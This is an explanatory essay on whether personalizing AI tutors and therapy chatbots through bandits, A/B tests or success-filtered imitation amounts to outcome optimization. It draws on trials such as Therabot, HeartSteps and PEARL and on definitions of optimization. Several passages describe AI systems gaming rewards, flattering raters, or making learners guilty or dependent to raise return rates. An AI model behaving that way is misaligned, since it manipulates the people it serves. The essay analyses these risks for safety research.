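# Whether personalization at scale inevitably becomes outcome optimization

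## Why an AI that imitates practitioners has to adapt to each user

AI systems now do some tutoring, coaching and counselling, which all aim to change the person who receives them. The two broad ways to train such a system are to have it imitate skilled human practitioners, or to reward it for results, such as better grades or fewer symptoms, and let training find whatever behavior produces them. Imitation looks safer because a system that only copies has no incentive to find harmful ways to get a result. But a system that serves thousands of different people has to treat them differently, and the easiest way to decide how is to look at what works for each of them. Personalizing this way seems to let results shape the behavior of a system whose safety depended on leaving them out.

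Suppose a company builds a study coach by training a language model, a program that predicts text, on transcripts of sessions with experienced human coaches. These transcripts are the *demonstrations*. The coaches work in eight equally common styles, such as drilling, asking Socratic questions, explaining at length, and mostly encouraging. *Pure imitation* means training the model only to predict what a coach would do in a given situation, without using information about how things turned out. If the training succeeds, the model's behavior follows the *base distribution*, the probabilities with which the coaches would produce each behavior in that situation. Without other information, each style has a one in eight chance.

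The *outcome* is what happens to the learner after the session, as distinct from how the session looks. The company wants the learner to have mastered the material after three months. Because three months is a long wait and mastery is hard to measure, the company also logs whether the learner returns the next day. This is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the intended outcome. A learner who never returns will not learn much, but a coach can also bring learners back by making every session pleasantly easy.

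### Why imitate at all

Good teaching works slowly. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes one-to-one tutoring projects that run for four to six months, in which building rapport takes up to a quarter of the first session and still up to a tenth of the last. It also notes that expert teachers add friction on purpose by holding back an answer so that the student has to attempt one. Training for commercial assistants favors complete answers in few turns. Holding back has immediate drawbacks, and its benefits appear weeks later, so a reward can teach it only by covering those weeks.

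Training on long-run results takes the whole course into account. The developer adds up the rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r₉₀ for ninety days, and adjusts the model toward whatever raised the total, whether that was patience, a message that made a learner feel guilty about a missed day, or a gradual effort to convince her that she cannot study alone.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested this on three simulated tasks in which the measured reward differed from what the designer wanted. A car rewarded for its distance to the right stayed on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. A hopping figure rewarded for leaning forward leaned until it fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points there. All three scored well on the reward and badly on the intended task. The tasks involved no people, so they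 demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how readily it would appear in coaching.

One response is *myopic training*, which rewards only immediate results, so the model gets no credit for changing the learner over time. This removes the incentive to slowly make the learner dependent, but also the incentive to teach patiently. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes adding an approval reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much an action improves future prospects. Training then maximizes the sum of the immediate and approval rewards one step at a time. A model can learn to hold back an answer if an experienced coach approves, but training doesn't reward a long scheme whose purpose the coach can't see. The model can still game a single step, for example by flattering the rater. All the foresight also has to come from the overseer, who must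 know what will help this particular learner.

A model that imitates practitioners also gets its foresight from people, but without any reward. The coach in the recording held back the answer because she expected a benefit in week six. The model learns to hold back the answer by copying her, so nobody has to reward it for the results in week six.

### The safety argument for pure imitation

The case for safety rests on three premises:

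1. The practitioners rarely do serious harm.
2. The imitator reproduces each behavior about as often as the practitioners do.
3. Nothing in the training rewards an effect on the user.

An AI that faithfully imitates practitioners should cause harm about as rarely as they do. If human coaches humiliate a learner in one session in ten thousand, a faithful imitator does so at about the same rate. Carey makes this part of the argument precise. U is the measured reward, I is everything that matters about an action but is left out of the measure, and U* = U + I is the action's true value. If I averages at least −k over the demonstrations, then a system that acts exactly as the demonstrators do has an average true value of at least their average U, minus k. This follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The argument therefore depends on the assumptions that the demonstrations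 are adequate and the copy is exact.

Leaving out any reward for effects matters because no model copies practitioners exactly. A model that misjudges what a coach would say will make errors, some of them bad, but without such a reward there is no reason for those errors to lean toward whatever grips learners. Training on results would push them in that direction. Practitioners also try to influence people, and a model that imitates them learns to persuade as they do. The argument shows only that the model will not use more persuasion than they do.

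Therabot, a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College have been building since 2019, gives some idea of how well the premises hold up in real systems. Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist who leads its development, described the early attempts in *Generative AI Chatbot Delivers Great Results for Mental Health*, an interview on the podcast Depresh Mode. His team first trained a model on posts from peer-support forums, and it responded to a statement of depression with similar expressions of despair. They then tried psychotherapy training videos. The model replied "Mm-hm", and a few turns later it blamed the user's problems on their relationship with their mother, whom nobody had mentioned. About one reply in ten was personalized and acceptable. The share rose to nine in ten after the team had experts write the dialogues and a second expert review each one before it entered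 the training data.

So the early models imitated practitioners tolerably well, and the problem was the behavior they had to imitate. "Mm-hm" is presumably harmless from a therapist who is nodding across the room. But practitioners earned their good record with this behavior in its original setting, and a text model copies it into a different one.

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau then randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waitlist. App users received daily prompts for four weeks and kept access without prompts for four more. Their symptoms had fallen further than the waitlist group's at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% for depression,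 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight. These are changes within the Therabot group, not differences from the waitlist group, so they do not measure how much of the improvement the app caused.

The staff's interventions matter more for the safety argument. Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, such as medical advice. Participants who used the app sent about 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 user messages. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, that his team monitored every message in near real time, so the count probably misses few responses that the team would have considered inappropriate. The results don't show how users would fare without that monitoring.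 In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved research studies (Valley News, 2026).

Therabot also only partly imitates practice. Its experts wrote what a good therapist ought to say, which is not quite a record of what therapists do. By Jacobson's account, the team fine-tuned two existing general-purpose models, Falcon and Llama 2, so the experts' dialogues added to whatever those models had already learned. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Valley News that the team trained its own model from scratch, which is hard to reconcile with Jacobson's account.

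Perczel and colleagues' tutoring system is closer to the study coach. They fine-tuned commercial models on transcripts from a collection of 100,000 hours of real one-to-one tutoring and compared them with the human tutors. Students did almost 30% of the talking with a human tutor and 5 to 15% with unmodified models; fine-tuning about doubled the students' share. The tuned models also got better at finding out a student's background and goals, but this took much longer to train, and they still found out much less than the human tutors had. The comparison used simulated students and did not measure learning, and two of the three authors run Polygence, the company that holds the recordings. The results are stronger evidence that a model can learn to sound like a tutor than that it can learn about the student it is tutoring.

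### Where the demonstrations run out

Suppose a forty-year-old nurse who is returning to statistics after twenty years starts using the study coach. No learner in the recordings closely resembles her. A faithful imitator picks each of the eight styles with equal probability, because the coaches as a group would. To use invented numbers, say she has an 80% chance of mastering the material under the one style that suits her and a 40% chance under any other. Picking a style at random gives her a 45% chance (1/8 × 80% + 7/8 × 40%), compared with 80% if the coach knew which style to use.

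An AI that imitates good coaches will copy their adapting to some extent. If coaches switch to worked examples when a learner says she is lost, the transcripts contain the switch and the model can learn it, with all three premises intact. But coaches also respond to much that never reaches the transcript. In preparing their data, Perczel and colleagues removed tutors' personal anecdotes and the "yeah" and "uh-huh" that interrupt the flow. They had good reasons, including clarity and privacy, but a tutor can tell partly from a half-hearted "uh-huh" that she has lost her student. The recordings also show only what each coach did, not how the same learner would have done under the other seven styles.

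*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools that illustrates the drawbacks of a single fixed teaching style. LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching and instructed to be Socratic, drafted messages to pupils in mathematics, and expert human tutors checked every draft before it was sent. Pupils whose tutor worked with LearnLM solved 66.2% of first problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for those with a human tutor alone, though the interval around the 5.5-point difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 and so includes zero. The tutors changed about a quarter of the drafts. In 44.3% of those changes, or about one in nine of all drafts, they adjusted the pacing, often because the questions went on after a pupil had understood and wanted to leave. The model's Socratic teaching was sound,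 but it needed the tutors to judge when each pupil had had enough.

In that trial, a person could make the adjustment. The same is true of *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), a tool that offers human tutors expert-derived strategies to choose from and edit. The study coach has no human tutor, so it needs another way to choose a strategy.

The company can adapt to each learner because it can see every day which ones came back. The obvious way is to try a style for a few days, keep it if the learner returns and change it if she does not. Developers of systems that imitate practitioners already lean in this direction. Jacobson told Depresh Mode that a psychologist may spend three to six hours on assessment before treating anything, but that users would not accept so many questions with nothing in return, so Therabot starts early on the problem the user came with. His team used users' reactions to choose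 a style, but it did so only once, for everybody. A psychologist outside the project told Valley News that good therapy begins with working out who the patient is. Perczel and colleagues call reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward responses that people rate highly, the "natural next step" for their tutor.

The repair seems innocent because it uses only styles that respectable coaches use, but it changes how often they appear. The style it settles on goes from one session in eight to nearly all of them, and the reason is its effect on the learner. If the nurse comes back because the coach praises everything, she will get that coach for three months. Carey proves that when nobody can bound the unmeasured effects of an action, any departure from the demonstrators' distribution can turn out arbitrarily badly, and only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. That worst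 case is far too pessimistic for eight ordinary coaching styles. How much less pessimistic we can be depends first on whether keeping the style that works is optimization, in the sense that made training on results dangerous, or only what any attentive tutor does. If it is optimization, the answer also depends on whether the company can limit it and still keep enough of the safety of imitation. One possible limit is a quantilizer, which draws at random from the better-scoring fraction of what practitioners would do.

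## Ways of adapting to a user, from prediction to selection by results

A company could make the study coach treat learners differently without any record of how they fared, or it could let measured results decide almost everything the coach does. The table lists seven methods across that range, ordered by how much information about results influences the coach's behavior. The order is rough toward the bottom, because an A/B test uses thousands of people's results to make one decision, while retraining lets every successful session change the model a little.

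| Method | Data it needs | Where results come in |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what a practitioner would do with this user | Transcripts, with facts about each client | Only through the practitioner's past experience |
| Imitate how practitioners change course | Transcripts of whole courses, in order | The client's visible progress, as the practitioner judged it |
| Let the user choose from a menu | The user's choice | The user's own sense of what has helped |
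| Choose by predicted outcome | Past sessions, each with its outcome | A model fitted to past clients picks the option |
| Contextual bandit | A result soon after every choice | Each new result shifts later choices |
| A/B test | A metric for large random groups | The better average decides what everybody gets |
| Retrain on filtered demonstrations | Transcripts labelled with outcomes | Successful sessions reshape the model itself |

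### Adapting without a score

Predicting what a practitioner would do with this user takes no new kind of training. The developer adds what it knows about the learner to the situation, x, and the model estimates P(a | x), the probability of each coaching behavior, a, in that situation. Suppose the transcripts note each learner's age and background, and the coaches explained at length in half their sessions with adults returning to study. The study coach will then explain at length to the nurse in about half of sessions, instead of one in eight. The transcripts don't have to include a learner exactly like her, since the model can combine what coaches did with older learners and what they did with beginners in statistics. The model has no information on whether the explanations helped. Any knowledge of results comes indirectly, through habits that the coaches formed over years of watching learners.

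To imitate how coaches change course, the model needs the whole three months in order. When the nurse gets three questions wrong in a row, it stops asking Socratic questions and explains, as the human coaches did. Her failure is a result that now affects the model's behavior, but only as one more fact about the situation. The model changes its approach because the coach in the recording decided that such a failure called for a change.

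The model will also miss what practitioners miss. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians had to predict which of their 550 patients would get worse during therapy. They named 3, but 40 got worse. A model that faithfully imitated those clinicians would presumably overlook most of the same patients.

With a menu, the learner chooses the style. The study coach describes its eight styles, and the nurse picks one and can switch at any time. She knows things about herself that aren't in any transcript, such as how she got through her nursing exams. But she may pick the style that feels best rather than the one that teaches her most. The company needs no outcome data for this and favors no style. That changes if it logs the picks and makes the most popular style the default, because some learners' reactions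 then determine what others get.

### Choosing by predicted outcome, and how records mislead

The company may have thousands of past sessions for which it knows whether the learner came back. It can use them to fit a model that estimates P(success | x, a), the chance that a learner like x returns after style a, and give each new learner the style with the highest estimate. How often coaches used a style no longer affects the choice, as long as they used it often enough to estimate its effect. If the model predicts a 75% chance that the nurse returns after encouragement and 70% after Socratic questions, that five-point difference is enough to raise encouragement from one in eight of her sessions to all of them.

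Those predictions can be badly wrong even with unlimited data, because coaches pick styles for reasons that the records omit. Some of those reasons also affect the result (*confounding*), so a style that tends to precede success may not cause it.

In an invented example, coaches use either encouragement or drilling with 100 discouraged learners and 100 confident ones. Compared with drilling, encouragement raises the return rate from 40% to 50% among discouraged learners and from 80% to 90% among confident ones. The coaches can hear who is discouraged, so they encourage 80 of the discouraged learners but only 20 of the confident ones, and drill the rest. Of the 100 learners who got encouragement, 40 + 18 = 58 return. Of the 100 who got drilling, 8 + 64 = 72 return. Anyone who sees only which style each learner got and whether they returned will conclude that drilling is better by 14 points,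 even though it is worse for both groups.

If the transcripts showed who was discouraged, the company could compare equally discouraged learners and get a correct estimate. Often they don't, and adding more transcripts of the same sort makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. The reliable remedy is to choose some styles at random, so that nothing about the learner can influence the choice.

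### Contextual bandits

A *contextual bandit* is an algorithm with this random element built in. It tries options on users, records the results and shifts toward what works for each kind of user. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to find the best one while paying for every pull. For the study coach, one day would go as follows.

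1. Observe. The algorithm takes in what is known about the learner, such as her last quiz score and how many days she has missed.
2. Choose. On most days it picks the style with the best estimated result for such a learner. On some days, say one in ten, it picks at random. Without this exploration it could settle early on a mediocre style and never discover a better one.
3. Record. The company logs whether she returns the next day.
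4. Update. The algorithm raises or lowers its estimate for that style with learners like her, and the next choice uses the new estimate.

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to walk, has run a bandit of this kind. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Five times a day, the algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion suited to the moment. It observes the user's location, recent steps and use of the app, among other things. It measures the result as the number of steps in the next 30 minutes, on a logarithmic scale, and updates its estimates every night. It explores by Thompson sampling, sending the suggestion with a probability equal to its current estimate of the chance that sending is better than not sending.

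The designers made two changes to this scheme. One was to keep the probability away from 0 and 1, so that researchers could later work out what the suggestions had caused. The version that ran kept it between 0.2 and 0.8, so the user had at least a one in five chance of not getting a suggestion, however strongly the results favored it.

The other change dealt with fatigue. A pilot study had indicated that suggestions worked less well, and that later activity was lower, when people had recently received many of them. An ordinary bandit algorithm, which counts only the next half hour, would send too many. The team therefore corrected for this by hand, adding a running total of recent messages that fades by 5% at each decision time and requiring a larger predicted benefit before sending a suggestion when the estimated later harm was greater. They could make this correction because the pilot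 had revealed the side effect. If a study coach bored its learners over two months or made them dependent, its designers would need to make a similar correction for harms that nobody had yet measured.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, examined whether the algorithm had adapted to its 91 users. Each user had a separate learner, which started from the pilot data and was updated only with that person's results. Among the 63 users with enough data, the forecasts for 18 leaned so consistently one way that the algorithm seemed to have learned what suited them. But when the researchers re-ran the algorithm in 500 simulations where suggestions had no effect, about a fifth of the runs produced a more extreme count than 18. Taken one at a time, 13 of the 18 cases still looked unlikely to be chance. There was stronger evidence that the algorithm had learned to respond to how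 regular a user's walking was at a given hour. This pattern appeared in 39 of 60 users, more than in any simulation. The researchers found nothing beyond chance for engagement with the app, which the designers had expected to matter.

The study coach would have even less data. Ninety days spread over eight styles gives about eleven results per style. If the nurse's true chance of returning is 80% after one style and 70% after another, then over eleven tries of each, the better style will tie with or do worse than the other almost 40% of the time. One learner's results are too few to select a style reliably, so the company has a strong reason to pool hers with everyone else's.

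Google did this in PEARL, a trial among users of its Fitbit activity trackers. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 13,463 adults to four groups for 60 days. One group got no extra messages. The other three got one message a day from the same library of about 155, which behavioral scientists had written or checked. For the second group, the app picked the theme and time of day at random. For the third, it favored themes that matched each person's answers to a survey about what kept them from exercising. For the fourth, a bandit algorithm chose among twelve combinations of theme and time, and the team retrained it every week on the group's pooled results. The team measured results by comparing each person's steps over the next 24 hours with their usual number.

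Daily steps in the bandit group started at about 5,600. In the first month, they rose by 296 more than in the group without messages, 218 more than in the group with random messages, and 238 more than in the group with survey-based messages. The survey-based group received expert-designed personalization that ignored results, and it did no better than the random group. So in this trial, any benefit from personalizing came from selection by results.

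That benefit is uncertain. None of the four comparisons the researchers had specified in advance, all for the second month, reached statistical significance. The bandit's lead had shrunk to 147 steps over random messages and 135 over survey-based ones. Its lead of 210 steps over no messages was significant but was not among the four. The analysis covered only 57% of those enrolled, mostly because participants had to use the tracker regularly and walk fewer than 8,000 steps a day at the start. Most of the researchers work at Google.

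It is also unclear how often the bandit selected messages rather than choosing them at random. According to the paper's formula, it chose at random 70 or 80% of the time, but the paper's next sentence implies the reverse. Its choices depended most on a person's earlier step pattern, weight and age, which barely change from day to day, so it mostly sorted people into types. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had little influence. Self-reports seem unreliable here anyway, because 11% of exit-survey respondents in the group without messages rated the customization of their messages favorably.

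*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller trial, which sent text messages for 24 weeks to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Daily steps rose by an estimated 19% in the group whose texts were chosen by a bandit algorithm, 1.6% in the group whose texts were chosen at random, and 3.9% in a control group that received only a weekly question about mood. The analysis included 168 people rather than the planned 276, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

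The bandit chose texts about the benefits of exercise 37% of the time, compared with 25% under random choice. Texts meant to build confidence fell from 26% to 19%. The largest changes were in how often it sent no message. It sent no motivational text 9% of the time, down from 24%, and no feedback on steps 6% of the time, down from 20%. Every text came from a bank that the researchers had prepared, and no category of text became more than about one and a half times as common. But because the criterion counted steps and gave no credit for leaving people alone, the program rarely did so.

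### Comparing versions and keeping the successes

An *A/B test* gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the groups on a metric. The company could give half its learners the current study coach and half a version that praises more, wait two weeks, and then give everyone the version that brought more learners back. Random assignment removes the confounding. The nurse's own results have little effect on which version she gets, because the company chooses the one that did best on average, though a version may itself include a method of adapting to her. PEARL used random groups this way to compare its three ways of choosing messages with one another and with sending no messages.

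Retraining on filtered demonstrations looks the most like imitation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes a simple method, which is to rank the demonstrations by how well they turned out, keep the top k percent, and train the model to imitate those. For the study coach, the company would keep only the transcripts of learners who came back. The model would still just learn to predict what a real coach said next, but the company would have used results to choose which sessions it learned from. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats training on successes alone as a form of reward-weighted training in which failures have a weight of zero.

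Bayes' rule gives the behavior of a model that imitates only the successes:

P(a | x, success) = P(a | x) × P(success | x, a) / P(success | x)

The first factor is how often practitioners produce behavior a in situation x. The fraction is the success rate after that behavior divided by the average success rate. A behavior that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as common, and one that practitioners never produce stays at zero frequency.

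Suppose coaches use style A 90% of the time and style B 10%, and learners succeed 30% of the time after A and 60% after B. The overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33. Among the successes, A accounts for 0.27 / 0.33, or 82%, and B for 0.06 / 0.33, or 18%, which is nearly double B's original share but still a minority. If the styles cause the difference in success, coaches who now use them in these proportions would raise the success rate from 33% to about 35.5%, while coaches who always use B would raise it to 60%.

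*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this modest shift is the exact solution of an optimization problem, even though nobody set one up. To a first approximation, the filtered model makes the largest improvement possible within a certain distance of the original behavior. That distance is the average of the squared relative changes in each behavior's frequency, weighted by the original frequencies. In the example, A becomes 0.91 times as common and B 1.82 times, so the distance is 0.9 × 0.09² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 0.074. The relative gain in success, from 33% to 35.5%, is also 7.4%. Russo shows that the two numbers are always equal for a single choice, so the filter moves the behavior far only when that brings a large gain. The same increase in frequency also adds more distance for a behavior that practitioners rarely produced, which limits shifts toward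 rare behaviors.

The result holds only if the filter uses the outcome the company cares about. Suppose coaches use encouragement and Socratic questions equally often. Learners return after 90% of encouragement sessions and 60% of Socratic ones, but 40% master the material with encouragement and 60% with Socratic questions. Keeping only the sessions that led to a return raises encouragement to 60% of sessions and lowers mastery from 50% to 48%. The same caution about moving far from the original behavior limits the damage, but the change is in the wrong direction. In Russo's general formula for proxies, the gain on the true outcome depends on how sharply the proxy separates the options, multiplied by the correlation between the two measures across options. When that correlation is negative, a sharper proxy does more harm.

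A stricter filter carries more risk. A behavior's share can grow by a factor of at most 1 / P(success | x), so a standard that one session in a hundred meets allows up to a hundredfold increase. Russo illustrates another danger with a hundred options, one of which reliably scores around 0.9 while the others average 0.5 and mostly land near 0 or 1. Raising the bar for success favors the reliable option at first. Beyond a certain point, though, that option rarely clears the bar while the erratic ones sometimes do, and the filtered system does worse than the original. A company that kept only the sessions of its most successful learners could likewise end up copying coaches whose results are erratic.

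Confounding can also cause the filter to lower the success rate. Russo proves that exact filtering can't do this if the practitioner's choice depends only on the recorded situation. In the example of the two hundred learners, 58 of the 130 who returned had received encouragement, so the filter would cut encouragement from 50% to 45% of sessions. Returns would fall from 65% to about 64.5%, because encouragement was the better style for everyone.

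### Therapists who track results

Human practitioners also select by results. Some therapists use what de Jong and colleagues call progress feedback. Their patients regularly fill in a standard questionnaire, at every session in most current systems, and the therapist uses the scores to decide whether to change the treatment. More advanced systems compare each patient's progress with the typical progress of earlier patients and warn the therapist when someone is doing much worse than expected.

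The measured benefit of feedback is small. The largest meta-analysis, by de Jong and colleagues, covered 58 studies and found that feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations more than therapy without it. Feedback also reduced the odds of dropping out, with an odds ratio of 1.19 in its favor. For patients who were not progressing well, the effect was 0.35 to 0.49 in this analysis and another when the therapist also received tools for finding out what was wrong. Warnings without such tools had no effect in some studies and may have demoralized people. The PEARL bandit's first-month lead over no messages was also about 0.15 standard deviations, though steps and symptoms are hardly comparable.

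Even these figures may overstate the method's benefit. In most of the studies, the questionnaire that therapists used to guide treatment was also the measure of success. A human therapist, like an automated system, can pursue a better score instead of a healthier patient, and patients who knew that their therapist was watching the score may have reported what they thought the therapist wanted.

The therapist and the bandit differ in how a score leads to a change in behavior. The therapist works on one client at a time and may try two or three changes over a course of treatment. The bandit in PEARL had 3,403 people in its group and could learn from up to 200,000 messages in 60 days. Feedback systems pool data from earlier patients to predict how a patient should be doing, but the therapist still chooses the response. She can decide that a worse score is a good sign because the client has finally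 started to talk about what happened to him. If she draws the wrong lesson, it affects the few clients she applies it to, whereas a pooled model would apply it to every similar user at once.

A model could also learn from these therapists by imitation. If the transcripts included the weekly scores, it would copy how the therapists respond to a bad score, including when they leave the treatment unchanged. Its behavior would then depend on each client's results, even though nobody had selected any response because of the result it produced.

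## What counts as optimization, and how much of it one choice contains

Whether a model that copies therapists' responses to bad scores is optimizing depends on the definition of optimization. AI safety researchers have proposed several, mostly with far more powerful systems than a study coach in mind. Some of the ways a company could personalize a study coach count as optimization under some of these definitions but not others.

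### Five definitions

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) defines optimization as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. To measure it, Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by some preference and finds the fraction that rank at least as high as the one achieved. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. If only one outcome in 1,024 ranks that high, the optimization power is 10 bits. Yudkowsky also applies the idea to plans, measuring how rare it is for a plan to have expected results that good.

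The fraction describes what would happen without optimization, so the amount of optimization measured depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) explicitly defines the baseline as a default probability distribution, which can describe what happens if nobody acts or if someone takes a default action. For the study coach, the obvious default is the base distribution, which describes what human coaches would do.

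*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that the word "optimization" covers two different things. A *selection* process can try any candidate, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. The simplest example is a filter that accepts some candidates and rejects others. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, and each move affects both the result and the moves still available. The candidates in a selection process can be counted directly, but a controller's alternatives are hypothetical, so any count of them is partly subjective. Demski presents the distinction as a rough clustering and admits to still being somewhat confused about it.

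Demski was responding to an essay on mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that are themselves optimizers. The essay uses "optimizer" only for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designers did the searching, so the cap is a product of optimization and not an optimizer. Demski thinks this definition leaves out too much. A plant achieves complicated things in varied surroundings without an explicit target, and a missile may steer by formula without comparing plans.

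*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization by how a whole system behaves, including the thing being changed, regardless of its internal structure. An optimizing system moves from a broad range of starting states to a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. If someone removes a few walls from a building site at night, the builders put them back the next day. A satellite doesn't qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because it only keeps in water that starts inside, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, since some systems recover from more kinds of disturbance than others. He also denies that every optimizing system has a separate part that does the optimizing. A tree, for example, grows back after losing a branch,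 though no single part of it directs the growth.

Under the counterfactual test proposed in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a system is an agent if it would change its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent by this test because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

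A thermostat is a less obvious case. It responds to temperature, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on whenever the room got cold, so it fails the test by itself. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to what actions achieve but the finished policy no longer adapts. They conclude that detecting goal-directed behavior often requires treating the creation process as part of the system.

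### Applying them to the study coach

Five designs make useful test cases. Four are familiar: the coach that predicts what an expert would do, the coach that also imitates how experts change course, the bandit, and the A/B test, after which a product team ships the version with the higher return rate. The fifth is a fixed questionnaire that assigns each learner the style that did best in an old trial for people with similar answers.

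The table lists a verdict for each, using the human coaches as the baseline for counting bits. The definitions come from general essays and papers, so applying them here takes some interpretation.

| Design | Bits beyond the human coaches | Selection or control | Internal search | Reaches a target despite disturbances | Would change if its effects changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting an expert | 0 | Neither | No sign of it | Weakly, if at all | No |
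| Imitating an expert who adapts | 0 | Control | No sign of it | Yes, after familiar setbacks | No |
| Fixed questionnaire | Up to 3, all from the trial | Product of selection | No | No | Only if the trial counts as part of the system |
| Bandit | 0 at first, then nearly 3 | Control | Yes, among eight styles | Yes | Yes |
| A/B test | 1 for two versions | Selection | Yes, by the team | Only if the team keeps testing | The team would, the shipped version wouldn't |

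Even the figure of zero for the predicting coach depends on the baseline. Compared with random strings of letters, any sensible sentence about statistics is extremely unlikely, so the coach's replies contain a very large number of bits. Those bits come from human coaches, who learned to speak and teach. Training is also a selection process, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings over many rounds to better predict the coaches, without regard to what happens to learners.

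The coach that imitates adaptation is harder to classify. When the nurse gets three questions wrong, the coach stops asking Socratic questions and explains. This is control by Demski's account, since the coach uses feedback to steer. It probably meets Flint's definition too, because the nurse and the coach together tend to return to making progress after a bad week, although some of that tendency comes from the nurse, who wants to learn statistics.

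The model fails the counterfactual test for the same reason as the thermostat. If long explanations began to confuse learners, human coaches would eventually notice and explain less. The model would still explain at length after three wrong answers, because the coaches in the recordings did. It adjusts its responses to how the learner is doing, but it wouldn't change its rule for choosing them if they stopped helping. The human coaches did the optimizing over years of practice, and the model copied the resulting habits.

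If the system includes those coaches, it passes. If long explanations had always failed, the coaches would have stopped giving them, the recordings would be different, and so would the model. By that reasoning, even the predicting coach is part of a goal-directed system, as is almost anything people have made. But including the human coaches gives the company no new reason to worry. The coaches' habits reflect what they were trying to do for learners and what they were unwilling to do to them, and the safety argument for imitation already starts from their record.

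The questionnaire resembles the bottle cap because the old trial compared the styles and the questionnaire only applies the result. Yudkowsky adds the condition that describing something as an optimizer is worthwhile only if that predicts its behavior better than a simpler description would. A list of which answers lead to which style predicts the questionnaire completely, so talk of goals adds nothing. It adds a lot for the bandit, because nobody can predict which style the bandit will try next Tuesday, but anyone who knows that it is optimizing for next-day returns can predict roughly where it will end up.

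It is less clear whether a system that only uses the results of past optimization is itself optimizing. Yudkowsky points out that programmers had to build Deep Blue, the chess computer, only once, but the program had to work out every game separately. In the comments under his post, one reader discusses a program that plays provably perfect checkers. Measuring optimization by effort, the reader points out, seems to imply, oddly, that playing checkers now takes no optimization, because the moves follow as mechanically as water running downhill. The reply was that a problem with a known solution is still an optimization problem.

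For safety, it makes sense to count the trial as part of the system, since the company chose what it would measure. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, gives an example in which leaving out the source of the data led to a mistake. One of its coauthors, Tom Everitt, had earlier proposed with colleagues that a content recommender should maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers commonly build such models from records of past users. The predictions then depend on how people's opinions shift after they see the content, and the recommender chooses what to show based on those predictions. On that reading, the recommender does influence opinions in a goal-directed way. The original proposal may have meant a model built differently, and its diagram doesn't make clear which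 kind was intended.

The same reasoning applies to a coach that chooses styles by predicted outcome and to the questionnaire. Suppose one of the eight styles makes learners anxious about missing a day, and the trial measured next-day returns. The questionnaire will assign that style to many people, but it will never get better at making them anxious, because nothing that happens after the trial can change it.

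A bandit has no such limit, except that it can use only the options it has. Demski classes bandits as control, even though they compare candidates and pick the best, because every trial counts. A learner who gets a bad style while the algorithm is exploring has a bad session that can't be undone. Learners in the losing half of an A/B test are in the same position, so an A/B test isn't purely selection either. The version that ships is as fixed as the questionnaire, and only the team's choices depend on the results.

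Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables someone includes in the model. A reasonable choice for the study coach is to include everything the company controls, such as its data, experiments and product decisions, and to take the human coaches as given. With that choice, the two imitating coaches do not depend on results in the relevant sense, but the questionnaire, the bandit and the A/B test do.

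### Bits in a single choice

Counting bits, unlike a yes-or-no verdict, distinguishes a company that slightly favors a better style from one that uses nothing else. If the coach always uses the best of eight equally common styles, one option in eight does at least as well, so the choice contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits of selection. Always using the second-best style contains 2 bits, because two of the eight do at least as well. Choosing at random from the best four guarantees at least 1 bit.

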